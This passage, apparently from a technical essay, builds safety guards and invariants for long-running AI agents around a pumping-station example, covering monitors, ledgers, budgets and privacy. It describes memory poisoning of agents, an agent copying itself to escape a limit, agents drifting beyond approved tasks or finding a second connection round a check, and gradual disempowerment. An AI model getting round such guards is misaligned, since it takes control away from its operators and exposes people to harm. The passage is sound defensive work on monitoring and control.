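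People reviewing an agent's requests also benefit from a record of the past. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests. The volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 39 when they saw the user's policy and a full log in time order, and 29 when they saw the same facts organised around the consequences of the request. The last difference is uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of a 7.9 percentage point reduction and a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8.

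### Memory that can only rise

A simpler kind of memory keeps only the worst level reached so far. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) summarises an agent's past with three labels: the most sensitive data it has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels), and whether it can undo its actions (three levels). After each action, the first two labels take the larger of their old value and the action's level, so they never fall. The third takes the level of the latest action. The 60 possible combinations fit in 6 bits.

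The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 runs. From these they estimated how likely an agent is to move from one risk level to another. Their monitor raises an alarm when a violation within the next few steps looks likely. On 72 test runs, it detected 36 of the 38 violations and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step without memory detected 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

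Their model also implies that any agent left unsupervised indefinitely will eventually commit a violation. Risk levels never fall in the fitted model, and each has some chance of leading to a higher one, so the probability of a violation approaches 1. The researchers advise interpreting this with care because real tasks end. Their runs had at most 25 steps, which gives little basis for predictions over five million. The result also describes agents without a guard. A guard that blocks every step into a violation makes the probability zero if its labels are correct.

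The labels can be wrong because histories that permit different future actions can produce the same 6 bits. Suppose an agent fetches a public web page, later reads a sensitive file, and then permanently deletes a scratch file. The published rules count this as a violation because the agent has at some point used the network and read sensitive data, and has just done something irreversible, even though no data has left. The labels also depend on the tool, not the content, so an email with the private details removed gets the same label as a leak.

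Over ten years, the agent will eventually read something sensitive and use the network, and from then on a guard with these labels would block every irreversible action. The operator could reset the labels, but this is sound only if the operator also removes the danger, for example by erasing the agent's working memory and the files it made from the sensitive data. The requirement then allows the agent the same future actions as one that has just started.

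### Memory that fails in service

The proof assumes that h changes only according to its formula. A real memory can also change when the power fails, the computer rounds a number, or someone tampers with it. The world model has to include these changes as steps, and the invariant has to hold after each one.

Tampering is a particular risk if the agent keeps the record itself. Lotfi and colleagues cite an attack that influences an agent's later decisions by planting false entries in its long-term memory, poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of it. They add that there is no widely accepted way to verify such a memory over time. Hossain and colleagues record the agent's actual tool calls instead of relying on its account of them.

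The safe default for a value lost in a restart depends on the rule. If the station loses the approval bit while the sluice is closed, it can safely restart with "not approved", and the operator has to approve again. But if it loses the timer that limits the pump to one start in 24 hours, restarting the timer at zero would permit a second start immediately, so the safe default is the full wait. The station should also save the new timer value before it starts the pump. If the power fails after the save but before the start, the station loses a permitted start but does not break the rule. With a full wait after each restart, power cuts more than once a day could keep the pump off for good, which this safety property allows.

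Rounding can stop a running total from rising. Single-precision floating point, a common format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216 it can represent only whole numbers. If the total is 9 million litres and the station adds 0.4 litres every minute, each result rounds back to 9 million, and the recorded total stays the same while the pump keeps running. Counting in whole millilitres avoids the problem, and a total of 10 million litres fits in 34 bits.

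Counters can also reach their limit. Let c count the ticks of a clock, and let M be the largest value c can hold. The condition "c is below M" is true at the start and throughout any test shorter than M ticks. But it fails the second check, because it holds when c = M − 1 and the next tick makes c = M. Strengthening the condition cannot help, because a clock that keeps running eventually reaches M − 1.

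Many computers set the counter back to 0 at the tick after M. The condition "c is between 0 and M" still holds after the reset and is inductive, but other parts of the system usually rely on "c equals the number of ticks so far", which is now false. A proof that treats c as an ordinary integer will miss this problem, because ordinary integers have no maximum. A 32-bit counter of tenths of a second lasts about 13.6 years, which is enough for the station's ten-year run but not if the operator extends the run to thirty.

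NASA probably lost its Deep Impact spacecraft to a fault of this kind. The craft launched in January 2005 and its original mission was due to end that August, according to Sky & Telescope's *Deep Impact Meets Its End* (2013), but it was still working eight years later. Controllers last heard from it on 8 August 2013. Lakdawalla's *Deep Impact in trouble* (2013) reproduced a mission team update that put the loss of communication between 11 and 14 August. An early NASA statement, in Clarksville Online's *NASA loses communication with Deep Impact Spacecraft* (2013), suggested that a software anomaly had left the computers rebooting continuously.

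The mission's chief scientist, Michael A'Hearn, was more definite, telling Spaceflight Now that running the craft for years past its design lifetime had caused an overflow in the on-board time, which led to the reboots. In National Geographic (2013), he said the fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013. However, The Planetary Society's *The Deep Impact Mission is officially over* gave the exact cause as unknown and mentioned only a "potential problem with computer time tagging".

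The date fits a 32-bit counter of tenths of a second that started on 1 January 2000, which would have run out 38 minutes and 49.6 seconds into 11 August 2013. SuikaWiki's *Deep Impactの日時*, quoting Wikipedia, calls this explanation speculation. A clock overflow is the likely cause, but the counter's size is a guess from the date. If A'Hearn was right, the failure began in the software meant to protect the craft, so a guard's counters belong in the world model too.

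A wider counter is the simplest remedy. With 64 bits, a count of tenths of a second lasts more than 58 billion years. A counter can also stop when it reaches M. The condition "c is the smaller of M and the number of ticks so far" is inductive, and it is enough for a rule that depends only on whether M ticks have passed.

Some rules, such as the limit of one pump start in 24 hours, need no date. After each start, the guard can set a timer to 1,439 minutes and reduce it by one each minute until it reaches 0. Every step keeps the timer between 0 and 1,439, so it won't overflow however long the station runs.

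## Slow cumulative harms

The timer for pump starts only has to cover the last 24 hours, but some damage builds up over the whole run, a little in each step. Limiting each step may not prevent it. The station's pump, for example, already draws at most 120 litres in any minute. That limit is an inductive invariant, and a guard needs no memory to enforce it, but the pump could stay within it for ten years and still ruin the aquifer.

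At the full rate, the deficit grows by 70 litres a minute and reaches the permitted 10 million litres in about 99 days. After ten years it would be about 368 million litres. The step limit holds in every state, but it does not imply the limit on the deficit. If each of n steps adds at most ε to the damage, the total is at most nε, and this bound grows as long as the system runs.

A tighter step limit can protect the aquifer. If the station never draws more than 50 litres a minute, no deficit builds up. The operator could also spread the permitted deficit over the whole run, but the extra pumping this allows depends on the run's length. It is 1.9 litres a minute over ten years and only 0.6 litres a minute over thirty. But either limit would stop the station from pumping at 120 litres a minute on a single dry afternoon, even after a month of rest. To allow that and still protect the aquifer,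 the guard has to keep track of the total.

### The aquifer ledger

Let d be the deficit in litres, starting at 0, and let p be the number of litres the station pumps in a minute. After each minute,

d′ = max(0, d + p − 50).

The guard permits a draw of p litres only if d + p − 50 is at most 10 million. The invariant is that d stays between 0 and 10 million, and the two checks are short:

1. At the start, d is 0.
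2. After a step, d′ is either 0 or d + p − 50. The guard has already checked that the second value is at most 10 million.

The guard always allows the agent at least one action, because a draw of 50 litres or less never increases the deficit. The condition is therefore a controlled invariant. When the deficit reaches its limit, the station has to ration the farms to 50 litres a minute, but it can keep supplying them.

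The proof assumes that the actual recharge rate is 50 litres a minute. If the rate might be lower, the guard should use the lowest value the world model permits, just as it allows for the flow meter's worst error. With no recharge, the ledger becomes a lifetime budget, like the one for the station's fuel.

The max(0, …) is needed because a full aquifer can't store any more water. Without it, a year of rest would take d down to −26.3 million, and the station could then draw a full aquifer down by 36.3 million litres before the guard stopped it. *Reachability games with relaxed energy constraints*, by Hélouët, Markey and Raha, calls this kind of cap a weak upper bound, meaning that any extra energy is lost once a store is full. *ω-Regular Energy Problems* (2022) argues that such a bound faithfully models physical systems with limited storage, such as electric vehicles.

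The ledger also limits how much the station can pump in any period. Since d′ is at least d + p − 50, each minute's draw p is at most 50 + d′ − d. When we add this up over W minutes, the deficits in between cancel, and only the last and the first remain:

total pumped ≤ 50W + (final d) − (initial d) ≤ 50W + 10,000,000.

| Any period of | Most the pump could draw, in millions of litres | Most the ledger allows, in millions of litres | Highest average under the ledger, in litres a minute |
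|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.17 | 0.17 | 120 |
| 1 year | 63.1 | 36.3 | 69.0 |
| 10 years | 631.2 | 273.0 | 51.9 |
| 30 years | 1,893.5 | 798.9 | 50.6 |

Conversely, if every period obeys this bound, the deficit d never exceeds 10 million litres, because d is the total excess since it was last 0. One 24-bit number is therefore enough to enforce a rule about periods of every length. But the ledger puts no extra restriction on a single day, so a daily limit would still need its own memory.

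### Why a log cannot refute an average

People often state a slow harm as an average, such as "in the long run, the station draws no more than the recharge". As shown earlier, this is a liveness property because, whatever the station has drawn so far, the pump could stay off from now on. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to measurements that assign a number to each run. It describes an imaginary "ghost monitor" that watches the run and tracks which values are still possible.

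A measurement is *safe* if the monitor can refute, after finitely many steps, every wrong claim that its value is at least v. It is *co-safe* if the monitor can do the same for every wrong claim that its value is at most v. Limits on harm are "at most" claims, so they need a co-safe measurement. The longest response time is co-safe because a single request that waits longer than v permanently disproves the claim that the longest response time is at most v.

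The long-run average response time is neither safe nor co-safe. After any finite log, every average from zero to infinity is still possible, because the logged stretch counts for less and less as the run goes on. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) defines an approximate kind of safety in which the monitor may miss violations smaller than a fixed margin. The average response time is not safe in this sense either, for any finite margin, because arbitrarily large values always remain possible.

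A log can rule out some averages if the system can do something irreversible. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) models the power use of a device that cannot undo a start in high-power mode. The device's highest possible average is 6. If it always receives the low-power input, its average is 2, and the log eventually rules out an average of 6 but never one of 4.

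It may still be possible to prove an average from the design. Chalupa and colleagues report that when each input leads to only one run, a computer can do all the standard checks on averages in polynomial time. When an input can lead to several runs, some of these checks become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can complete them in every case.

### Replacing an average with a bounded excess

The ledger is a stricter requirement than a long-run average of at most 50 litres a minute. It limits the average draw over W minutes to at most 50 + 10,000,000/W, which approaches 50 as W grows. A station can meet the long-run average and still violate the ledger. If it pumps at the full rate for ten years and at 50 litres a minute ever after, its long-run average is exactly 50, but its deficit stays at 368 million litres permanently.

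In a model with finitely many states, however, an agent that can guarantee the average can also guarantee some fixed limit on the excess. Researchers proved this for games in which the agent chooses the next step in some states and its environment chooses in the others. Each step has a weight, which for the station is the water the aquifer gains, 50 − p. In a *mean-payoff game*, the agent must keep the long-run average weight at 0 or above. In an *energy game*, it starts with some credit, and the credit plus all the weights so far must never fall below 0. The station's credit is the permitted deficit of 10 million litres.

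*Energy Structure of Optimal Positional Strategies in Mean Payoff Games* (2015) states that the agent can guarantee an average of at least v exactly when, for some starting credit, it can win the energy game with v subtracted from every weight. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) note in *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* that energy requirements are closed sets, which makes them safety properties. The operator can therefore replace a requirement on the average, which cannot be refuted from a log, with an energy requirement whose violations always show in a log.

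One direction of the proof is easy. If the credit c plus the total weight never falls below 0, the average weight after t steps is at least −c/t, which approaches 0.

The other direction uses the fact, restated in *Fair Quantitative Games* (2025), that the agent can win either game by always making the same choice in the same state. Suppose such choices guarantee an average of at least 0. Then no loop that is still possible has a negative total, because the surroundings could repeat such a loop forever and bring the average below 0. Any finite stretch of the run consists of loops and a path that visits no state twice, so with n states the path has at most n − 1 steps. If no step loses more than w, the total never falls below −(n − 1)w, and a credit of (n − 1)w is enough. *Energy Parity Games* (2010) uses the same amount for games in which the agent must also keep returning to certain states.

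For example, suppose the station repeats a fixed daily schedule that draws 50 litres a minute on average. The schedule has 1,440 states, one for each minute, and no minute loses more than 70 litres. The deficit therefore never exceeds 1,439 × 70 = 100,730 litres, which is well within the permit.

A yearly schedule can have the same average and still break the permit. If the station pumps at the full rate for five months and stops for seven, it averages exactly 50 litres a minute, but the deficit reaches 15.3 million litres each year. The equivalence guarantees only that *some* limit on the excess exists, so the operator must check that this limit is within the permitted deficit. Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues studied whether an endless schedule can keep the total within fixed limits, between 0 and a given upper bound.

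The equivalence can fail if the model has infinitely many states. A controller with an unlimited counter could pump at the full rate for one minute and then rest until the aquifer refills, then pump for two minutes and rest, then three, and so on. Its long-run average is 50 litres a minute, but the deficit eventually exceeds any limit.

With several resources, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the equivalence holds if both sides use finite memory. They also proved that deciding whether the agent can win is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large model. One of their examples shows why reserves need testing against changing surroundings. An agent starts with 2 units of one resource and none of another. This is enough if the surroundings always behave the same way at the same point, but the agent can lose if they behave one way the first time and another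 the next. One more unit of either resource would prevent this.

### Why fading memories and discounts fail

A guard can miss a steady excess draw if its record decays over time, which a designer might prefer so that an old incident doesn't restrict the agent for ever. Suppose the guard keeps a number m, reduces it by 0.1 per cent each minute, and then adds that minute's excess draw. At the full rate of 70 litres a minute, m′ = 0.999m + 70. This settles at 70,000, where the reduction each minute equals the 70 litres added. An alarm set at 100,000 therefore never sounds, even though the true deficit passes 10 million litres on day 100.

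The condition "m is at most 70,000" passes the induction rule, since 0.999 × 70,000 + 70 = 70,000. The proof is correct, but it bounds m rather than the deficit. Half of any entry in m fades within 12 hours, so m mostly reflects the last day or two.

Lowering the alarm level doesn't solve the problem. An alarm set at any level T misses a steady excess of T/1,000 litres a minute, however long it lasts. To keep a steady excess within the permit for ten years, T would have to be about 1,900, and the alarm would then sound after 28 minutes of ordinary pumping at the full rate.

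A fading memory is appropriate when the harm fades at the same rate, as with a pollutant that loses 0.1 per cent of its mass each minute. But the aquifer recovers by a fixed 50 litres a minute. At a deficit of 10 million litres, a memory that fades by 0.1 per cent a minute would reduce the recorded deficit by 10,000 litres a minute, 200 times the real recharge.

Another tempting repair is to discount harm according to when it happens. If xᵢ is the harm in minute i, the discounted total is

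x₀ + λx₁ + λ²x₂ + …,

where λ is slightly below 1. Boker and colleagues show that discounted sums are both safe and co-safe. After enough steps, every possible continuation gives almost the same total, so a log can refute any wrong claim about it. A cap on discounted harm is therefore a safety property.

But the log is enough to determine the total only because later harm hardly counts. With a half-life of one year, a litre of excess at the end of year ten counts as 1/1,024 of a litre. Even if the station pumped at the full rate for ever, the discounted total would be only about 53 million litres. If the operator caps this total at 10 million litres and the station causes no deficit for the first two and a half years, the station could then pump at the full rate for ever without reaching the cap. By the end of year ten, the true deficit would be 276 million litres.

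Discounting also rewards an agent for delaying harm, because later harms count for less. Economists discount money for reasons such as the interest it could earn, but farms need as much water in year ten as in year one. For a physical limit, the ledger should include each litre in full until the aquifer replaces it.

### Harms that appear long after their cause

Suppose the agent cleans its filters once a day with 10 grams of a chemical that takes three years to seep through the ground to a spring. The spring can tolerate 5 kilograms in total. A guard that measures the chemical at the spring detects none for three years, by which time about 11 kilograms are in the ground. The agent can then stop cleaning the filters, but it can't recover the chemical it has already released.

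"No more than 5 kilograms have reached the spring" is thus not a controlled invariant, because it holds in some states from which no action can keep it true. The remedy is to count the harm when the agent causes it. Let r be the total amount the agent has released. The guard blocks any cleaning that would take r above 5 kilograms, so the last permitted cleaning is on day 500, long before any of the chemical reaches the spring. The amount that reaches the spring can't exceed r, so keeping r within the limit also satisfies the original requirement.

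The guard should count each action as causing the largest harm that the world model allows. If tests show that the soil always destroys at least half of the chemical, the guard can count 5 grams for each cleaning instead of 10. It can also subtract part of the counted harm later, but only when a measurement shows that this part can no longer happen. A lack of damage so far is not enough, because the damage may appear later.

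Charging for a release when it happens also covers harm that appears after the run ends. A release in year nine reaches the spring in year twelve, after a ten-year log has closed. However, the ledger can't include a charge for an effect that nobody knows about. A cap on releases of untested substances would limit the possible damage, but choosing the cap would take some guesswork.

### Harms that many agents share

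Even if each agent keeps a correct ledger, the total harm may be too great. Suppose 20 stations draw from the same aquifer, and each station's ledger credits it with the whole recharge of 50 litres a minute. If each pumps exactly 50 litres a minute, every ledger shows a deficit of zero. Together they draw 1,000 litres a minute, so the true deficit grows by 950 litres a minute and passes 10 million litres in just over a week.

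One solution is to divide both the recharge and the permitted deficit equally among the 20 stations. Each station counts only 2.5 litres a minute of recharge and may run up a deficit of 500,000 litres. The invariant is that the true deficit is at most the sum of the 20 recorded deficits. It holds at the start, when all the deficits are zero. In each minute, the true deficit changes by the total draw minus 50 litres, and the sum of the recorded deficits changes by at least that much. The stations don't need to communicate, but some of the water may go unused. A station that pumps at the full rate reaches its limit in about three days, even if the other 19 are idle.

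A shared ledger avoids this waste but needs coordination. Suppose it shows a deficit of 9,999,900 litres and all 20 stations request 120 litres each. Each request is acceptable on its own, since it would bring the deficit to 9,999,970. If 20 guards approve them at the same time, the deficit rises to 10,002,250. The ledger therefore has to process requests one at a time and record each approved draw before checking the next.

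A software agent can also escape any limit by copying itself if the copy starts with an empty ledger. The world model should therefore include copying as a step, and the guard should make the original and the copy share the remaining allowance.

These methods assume that harms are additive, but some aren't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It classes this risk as non-linear and involving many agents. In such a case, two disruptions can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The harm counted against each agent then has to assume the worst that the others might do, which requires knowing what that worst case is.

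### Harms with no agreed measure

Other slow harms lack a clear unit like the litre in the aquifer's ledger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as they gradually hand over work and decisions to AI systems, even if no system seizes power. According to the paper, these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people, and the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

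This resembles the problem with step limits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the drift can happen while each AI system correctly follows its own specification. They think people might not notice in time because rapid economic growth could mask the loss. They argue from incentives and from comparisons with cases such as oil-rich states that depend little on taxing their citizens. These arguments don't establish how fast human influence would fall.

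*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, observing that such accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, the drift might stop too. An invariant has to hold whether or not progress continues, so it does not depend on a forecast. But limits on AI have drawbacks, and the forecast affects how much people should be willing to give up to maintain the invariant.

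A ledger for human influence would need a way to measure influence, an estimate of how much each action reduces it, and a limit on the total reduction. Kulveit and colleagues list possible measures, but they say that many of the systems to be measured lack external reference points, and they leave open what the critical thresholds are. Each measure could also show no problem while human influence declines.

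| Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP, around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century | Employers could pay people for work that no longer affects anything |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | A manager who approves every AI recommendation unread could count as the decision-maker |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | People could write what AI systems suggest |
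| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Short laws could leave the important details to AI systems |

Limiting one of these measures could also make another problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that makes up for lost wages by redistributing the profits from AI. People keep their incomes but come to depend on the state, while the state depends less on them. An invariant would therefore have to cover several measures at once.

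A minimum for labour's share of GDP would also be hard to enforce. A single agent's guard can't maintain it, because every other employer's decisions affect the share. A government has more control, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

The main danger is that the loss becomes irreversible, so a more practical measure might be how much people could still take back. For each essential service, the ledger could record the time since people last ran the service for a week without AI. This interval is easy to define and audit. It also matters for the pumping station, because after ten unattended years there may be nobody on the farms who can operate the pump.

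A guard can't make people hold such a drill, so the agent can't guarantee that people run the station themselves at least once a year. But it can guarantee that the station draws at most 50 litres a minute if more than a year has passed since the last drill. This invariant needs only a timer, and it gives the farms a reason to hold the drill. It covers only part of the problem, because people who know how to run the pump may still have no say in who gets the water.

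## Resource budgets and reserves

A budget fits the form of an inductive invariant more easily than any other requirement. Let G be the amount granted, s the amount spent so far and r the amount remaining. The invariant has two parts:

s + r = G and r ≥ 0.

At the start, s is 0 and r is G. An action that uses c units moves c from r to s, so s + r stays equal to G. The guard allows the action only if c is at most r, so r never falls below 0. This proof needs no assumption about recharge, unlike the one for the aquifer's ledger.

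Both parts are necessary. If a faulty program credits the same refund twice, r stays above 0 but s + r exceeds G, so the agent can spend more than the operator granted.

### The fuel reserve

The station must always keep enough of its 6,000 litres of fuel to shut down properly. The condition "the fuel is not negative" is too weak to guarantee this. It holds with 10 litres left, but the 60-minute shutdown can use 30 litres, so the station could run out of fuel after 20 minutes.

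To find a stronger condition, we can work backwards from the end of the shutdown. With no minutes left to run, the station needs no fuel. With one minute left it may need 0.5 litres, with two minutes 1 litre, and so on. Let f be the fuel in litres and k the number of shutdown minutes still to run, which is 60 while the station operates and 0 once it is off. The condition is

f ≥ 0.5k.

It holds at the start, because 6,000 is more than 30. Three kinds of step can follow.

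- A minute of operation uses at most 0.002 litres and leaves k at 60. The guard allows it only if f is at least 30.002, so at least 30 litres remain afterwards.
- A minute of shutdown uses at most 0.5 litres and reduces k by 1. Since f was at least 0.5k, it is now at least 0.5k − 0.5 = 0.5(k − 1), which is what the new k requires.
- A minute with the station off uses no fuel and leaves k at 0.

The agent can always keep this condition true, because it can start the shutdown from any operating state that satisfies the condition. But waiting also burns fuel, so the guard has to start the shutdown if the agent does nothing.

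At the highest rate of use, the fuel above the reserve lasts about 5.7 years. The station then shuts down, and the farms get no water from it for the remaining 4.3 years. The invariant holds throughout, since it requires only that the station can stop properly. Using the 30-litre reserve would have kept the station going for only another ten days. Ten years at the highest rate would take about 10,549 litres, including the reserve.

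The size of the reserve depends on the world model. Suppose a fault can force the shutdown to start again. If this happens with one minute to go, the station may have only 0.5 litres left when it needs 30. If at most n more restarts can happen, the condition f ≥ 0.5k + 30n is enough. A restart sets k back to 60 and reduces n by 1, so the station then needs 30 + 30(n − 1) = 30n litres, which it has. If restarts are unlimited, no tank is large enough.

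### Worst-case and metered costs

The guard can account for fuel as it does for the filter chemical, by reserving the most an action could use and returning the unused part once it has a measurement.

If the station's guard subtracted 0.002 litres every minute and never read the gauge, it would end service after 5.7 years even if the station used only half that much. If the guard read the gauge every minute, the station could run at that lower rate for more than eleven years. If the gauge can read 20 litres too high, the guard should stop operation when the reading falls below 50.002 litres.

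This method fails when there is no limit on how much of the budget a single action can use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes the problem for agents built on LLMs, whose providers charge by the token (a short piece of text). The monitor gets a call's token count only after the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Limiting the length of each reply helps, because the guard can then reserve enough tokens for the longest possible reply.

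*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which LLM agents overran their budgets. It also presents a software library that prevents a program from compiling if it copies a budget or uses one after giving it away. A program can still discard a budget, so the library guarantees s + r ≤ G rather than s + r = G, which is enough to prevent overspending. However, the limit in dollars still depends on an assumption about each call's estimated cost.

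### Refills, several resources and running out

If the operator can refill the tank, G becomes the total delivered so far. A delivery only raises f, so it preserves the fuel invariant whenever it comes, but the guard must not count it before it arrives. For a regular allowance, the operator also has to decide whether unspent amounts carry over. If they do, an agent that gets 100 dollars a month and spends nothing from January through November could spend 1,200 dollars in December.

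With several resources, each needs its own balance, and the guard checks all of them before each action. The reserve condition has to require enough of every resource to complete at least one shutdown procedure. Suppose the normal shutdown uses 30 litres of fuel and 1 unit of battery charge, and a slower procedure uses 5 litres and 10 units. With 10 litres and 2 units left, the station has enough fuel for the slow procedure and enough charge for the normal one, but it can't complete either.

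The guard may eventually block every productive action. This is harmless if doing nothing uses none of the budget, as is usually the case for an agent that spends only money. Otherwise the agent needs a final state that uses none of the budget, and a reserve large enough to reach it. For example, an agent that has used up its message allowance can't report a fault unless the guard reserved a message for that purpose.

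A fixed percentage is a poor guide to the size of this reserve. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent of a budget for coordination and unexpected costs. That would be 600 to 900 litres for the station's tank, at least 20 times what the shutdown needs, but at most 15 litres for a 100-litre tank, half of what the shutdown needs.

### Budgets for sub-agents

A software agent can divide its work among other agents and give each of them part of its budget. Total spending stays within the original budget if each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives out never exceeds the budget it received.

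The proof is by induction on the tree of agents. An agent with no sub-agents spends at most its budget. Suppose each sub-agent, together with the agents below it, stays within the budget it received. Then the parent and all the agents below it together use at most what the parent itself spends plus the budgets it gave out, which the rule keeps within the parent's budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this for six resources at once. Its method checks the planned tree before any agent calls a model, and retries draw on the same pool as first attempts.

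Ye and Tan tested a similar rule on 50 research topics, with three agents working on each. They found no violations, meaning that the budgets added up correctly. But the agent that used 56,000 tokens was in this experiment, and it overspent its share.

As with the shared aquifer ledger, the check and the spending must be an indivisible step. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents whose purchases of $45,000 and $60,000 exceed a shared budget of $100,000 if both check before either spends. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. One program with access to the whole state checks each proposal against the invariants, then commits or refuses it. Sterling proves that every state the system can reach then satisfies the invariants, whatever the agents propose. The program will still enforce an invariant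 that misstates the policy.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Even correct allocations can lead to overspending when messages get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to agents A and B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
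3. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's share and gives it to B.
4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's payment goes through after all.

The agents have now made three payments from a budget of two. Waiting longer before step 3 would not prevent this, because the coordinator can't distinguish a failed payment from one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money charged while the outcome is uncertain. They divide the budget into six parts:

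available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money moving between agents counts as in transit. Before a payment, the agent reserves the most that the payment could cost. Once the payment may have been sent, the agent quarantines this amount. When a valid receipt arrives, the agent marks the actual cost as committed and releases the rest. The whole amount becomes available again only with proof that the payment did not happen and never can. If nobody can determine whether it happened, the agent permanently forfeits the amount. This prevents overspending, but a long-running agent may gradually lose part of its budget to payments that nobody can trace.

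Zhu and Wang proved that the equation survives crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. They checked small versions of the model exhaustively and ran crash tests with two processes. The tests detected a deliberately faulty version that gave refunds after a timeout. The proof assumes that every payment goes through a gateway that enforces its maximum cost. Zhu and Wang state that their method offers no firm limit where nobody can enforce such a maximum.

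### Subgoals that an agent sets itself

An agent that runs for years will also set itself new subgoals, which could gradually expand the resources it uses. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats each new subgoal as a request that needs a separate checker's approval. The operator first approves a root contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the available resources, the outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing.

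Each subgoal has a *resource envelope*, the resources it may use. The combined envelopes of subgoals that can run at the same time must fit within the parent's envelope and the root contract's. A replacement subgoal must fit the same limits, so the agent can't regain resources by changing its plan. The checker examines each subgoal before it becomes active and checks again just before the agent carries out each action, because the policy or the state may have changed in between.

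The main theorem is that, under eight assumptions, the agent's actions always follow a permitted sequence and never cause a forbidden state that the model includes. Every subgoal stays within the envelopes above it, and none can drop an unmet obligation. The proof is by induction over steps, with separate cases for approving a subgoal and carrying out an action. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, each of which could fail at the pumping station over ten years.

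| | Assumption | Possible failure at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Every protected action goes through the check | The agent finds a second connection to the pump |
| A2 | The action carried out is the one the checker approved | A software update changes what a pump command does |
| A3 | The model covers the effects of each action, and observations are sound | A worn valve leaks |
| A4 | The list of what each subgoal might do is complete | A repair subgoal can also order parts |
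| A5 | The checker approves only changes that meet the rules | The checker has a bug |
| A6 | Policy changes, new subgoals and actions happen in one definite order | The operator cuts the budget while a payment is leaving |
| A7 | The starting goal is safe and matches the contract | The first plan already includes a forbidden state |
| A8 | One principal and one root contract govern the run | Two groups of farmers each give the agent a contract |

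Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of test workflows. In each pair, one kept to the approved task and the other drifted outside it. The full system completed all 48 legitimate workflows and none of the drifting ones. A simple list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifting workflows reach a forbidden state. A stronger baseline, which checked whole sequences of actions, prevented every forbidden state but let 11 drifting workflows finish. Five of those 11 had extended their resources without changing their actions in any way this check covered, so resources need a separate check.

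The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and used no language model, so the results show that the program follows its rules, but not how often a real agent would drift or how well it would work under those rules.

The program also doesn't limit how much of a resource subgoals use, which is an important gap for budgets. It represents an envelope as a set of resource names and checks that a subgoal's set lies within its parent's. This can stop a subgoal from using a second fuel tank, but it can't stop two subgoals from each planning to use 60 per cent of the first. Zhu and Wang make no claim about amounts that subgoals use at the same time. An operator who needs limits on amounts would have to add a ledger like the six-part one.

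### Privacy budgets

Litres and dollars can be added up directly, but adding up some other quantities requires a proof that addition is valid. Privacy loss is a well-studied example.

Suppose the station publishes weekly statistics on the farms' water use. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one farm's records can affect the results. An analysis M, which adds random noise to its answers, has privacy cost ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one farm's records and any set S of possible results,

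P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If the station publishes two analyses with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of any pair of results changes by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The losses therefore add, and a guard can limit the total just as it does for fuel. Privacy depends on the probabilities of many possible results, so it is a hyperproperty and no single run can violate it. The theorem still lets the station guarantee privacy by limiting the total loss within each run.

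A weekly report published for ten years requires about 522 analyses. If each has a privacy loss of 0.01, the total is 5.22. A theorem called advanced composition gives a lower total if the operator accepts a small probability δ that the bound fails. The total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses. With δ at one in a million, the standard formula gives about 1.25.

But this formula assumes that the privacy loss of each analysis is fixed in advance, whereas an agent might choose the next one after seeing earlier results. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016), by Rogers and colleagues, introduced two tools for that case. A *privacy filter* acts as a guard by stopping the analyses before they exceed a preset budget. A *privacy odometer* gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss so far, without a preset budget.

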